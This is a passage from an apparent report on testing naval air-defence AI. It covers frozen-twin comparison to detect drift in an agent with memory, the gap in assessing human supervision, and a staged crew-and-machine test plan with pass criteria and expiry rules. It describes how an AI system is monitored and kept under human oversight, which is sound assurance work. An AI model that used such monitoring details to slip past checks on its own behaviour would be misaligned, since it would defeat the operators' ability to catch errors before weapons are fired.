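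The software and its version number have not changed all week, so ordinary configuration control gives no reason to repeat the tests. But the testers never examined an agent with this memory, so it is no longer the same test article (the system that produced the evidence). Wiping the memory every night would return the agent to the state that was tested, but it would also remove the continuity between watches that the navy bought the agent to provide.

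Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the system as approved, and regularly running it on a sample of the live data. Suppose two fresh copies disagree on 2% of inputs through ordinary random variation. If the fielded agent has not changed, it and its twin should disagree on about ten of 500 inputs. Twenty or more disagreements would occur by chance in only about one comparison in 300, so 20 is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. Someone has to review the cases, because the fielded agent may differ from its twin after learning something useful about local traffic. The review is much easier if the agent records where each item in its memory came from.

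The twin used as the standard of comparison should stay frozen, because if engineers keep updating it to match recent behaviour, a slow decline can become part of the standard.

### Why the study leaves supervision unassessed

Richard and colleagues call supervision the largest gap, but they give two reasons for not assessing the evidence for it. First, supervision is a property of the operator and the system together, so testing it takes experiments with human subjects, which their collection of practices does not cover. Second, supervision depends on stability. An officer's trust is well judged only if it matches the system's reliability, and nobody can check that match without a measured baseline for reliability.

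This is a reasonable limit for one study, but it leaves out human supervision, the safeguard that armed forces promise most often. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that until testers have criteria for supervision, the promise of human oversight rests on an operator being present.

Their second reason is much weaker for older equipment. A launcher that runs a fixed rule behaves the same way from week to week, so a navy can already measure its error rates and test whether officers catch the errors, by planting false tracks and checking for the other signs of nominal supervision. For an agent with memory, testers could save its memory at several points during an exercise and test crews with each saved version. This would give a baseline for each version, but not for memories that form later.

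### A test sequence for people and machine together

The following sequence tests the crew and the machine under the conditions in the 12-cell grid. It is for the ship's air defence in open water during a war, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What testers do | Pass criterion | When the result expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Run the officer alone, the machine alone and both together on the same tracks | Together, no worse than the better of the two alone; at most 20 wrong engagements in 3,000 harmless tracks | After a year, or when the software, firing rule or display changes |
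| Surprise events | Play 20 situations that outsiders wrote | Acceptable result in 16; no interceptor fired at a harmless object | After six months; each situation after one use |
| Loss of communications | Cut, degrade and restore links | Every launcher follows its written rule; the crew identify the failed source within 15 s | After six months, or when the network changes |
| Handover | Return decisions to the officer at different loads | 95% of handovers finish within the time budget | After three months, or when a third of the watch team changes |
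| Review after fielding | Examine logs; replay live data to a frozen twin if the system learns | Error rates within the baseline limits; fewer than 20 disagreements in 500 | Every month |

Measuring the baseline takes many tracks. If a team made no errors on 300 harmless tracks, testers could be 95% confident that its rate of wrong engagements is below 1%. But a team with a true rate of 0.5%, the same as the invented officer's, would make at least one error 78% of the time and fail. Allowing up to 20 errors in 3,000 tracks gives the same confidence, and that team would pass about 92% of the time. At 15 s a track, the larger test would take one officer 12.5 hours, so testers would spread it over several days and more than one crew. They should also include hostile tracks. A peacetime rule near an air route would need a much stricter limit on wrong engagements. If the machine also makes forecasts,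 the baseline should include scores for those.

The friendly missile and the *Missouri*'s chaff would have been good surprise events before the accidents that made them familiar. The crew should not know which exercise contains the surprise, or even whether it is an attack. Twenty situations are too few to establish a failure rate, so this stage is mainly for finding faults. Testers also need to keep the system away from live weapons and outside networks. Richard and colleagues point out that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures involving cyber capabilities in their own evaluation programmes.

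A link that drops in and out needs its own trial, because a crew may notice a dead link but go on trusting an intermittent one. Testers should disconnect the officers' console and check that the launcher releases decoys but no interceptors, as its rule requires. When the links return, testers should check whether any delayed orders still take effect.

The handover criterion uses the 95th percentile because many decisions can be late even when the average is within budget. In the invented example, the officer takes 55 s on average to regain the picture and decide, within a budget of 62 s. If times vary normally with a standard deviation of 10 s, about 24% of handovers will still be too late. Finishing 95% of them in time would require a budget of about 71 s. Possible remedies are to give the officer a longer warning, shorten the handover with a better display, or let the machine fall back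 on decoys when the officer has not decided.

With reviews after fielding, somebody has to keep renewing the decision to use the system. Richard and colleagues want someone to be responsible for any uncertainty that testing leaves, and they want stated conditions under which the evidence expires. Expiry dates account for slow changes, such as fading skills, that nobody would report as an event. Some conditions should also be tied to events, because a sudden change can invalidate a result before its expiry date. If the enemy introduces a new missile the day after a successful test, for instance, the result may already be worthless even with 11 months left.

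Expired test results should not always require repeating every test. If testing takes 30 days and the supplier updates the software every 14, each version will be out of date before its results arrive. Richard and colleagues mention screening rules for deciding which evidence remains valid after a given change, and plans that approve a limited range of changes in advance. A new colour for hostile tracks might require repeating only part of the crew trials, while a new method of classifying tracks would require repeating nearly the whole test sequence.

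A result may also expire in the middle of a campaign, when the ship can't leave for tests. The captain could then keep the decoys automatic and return the interceptors to human approval, but the ship could then launch very few interceptors in time against 900 m/s missiles. The test plan should therefore state who may extend an expired result, for how long and with what limits. An extension might last 48 hours, apply only in open water and require approval from an officer outside the ship.
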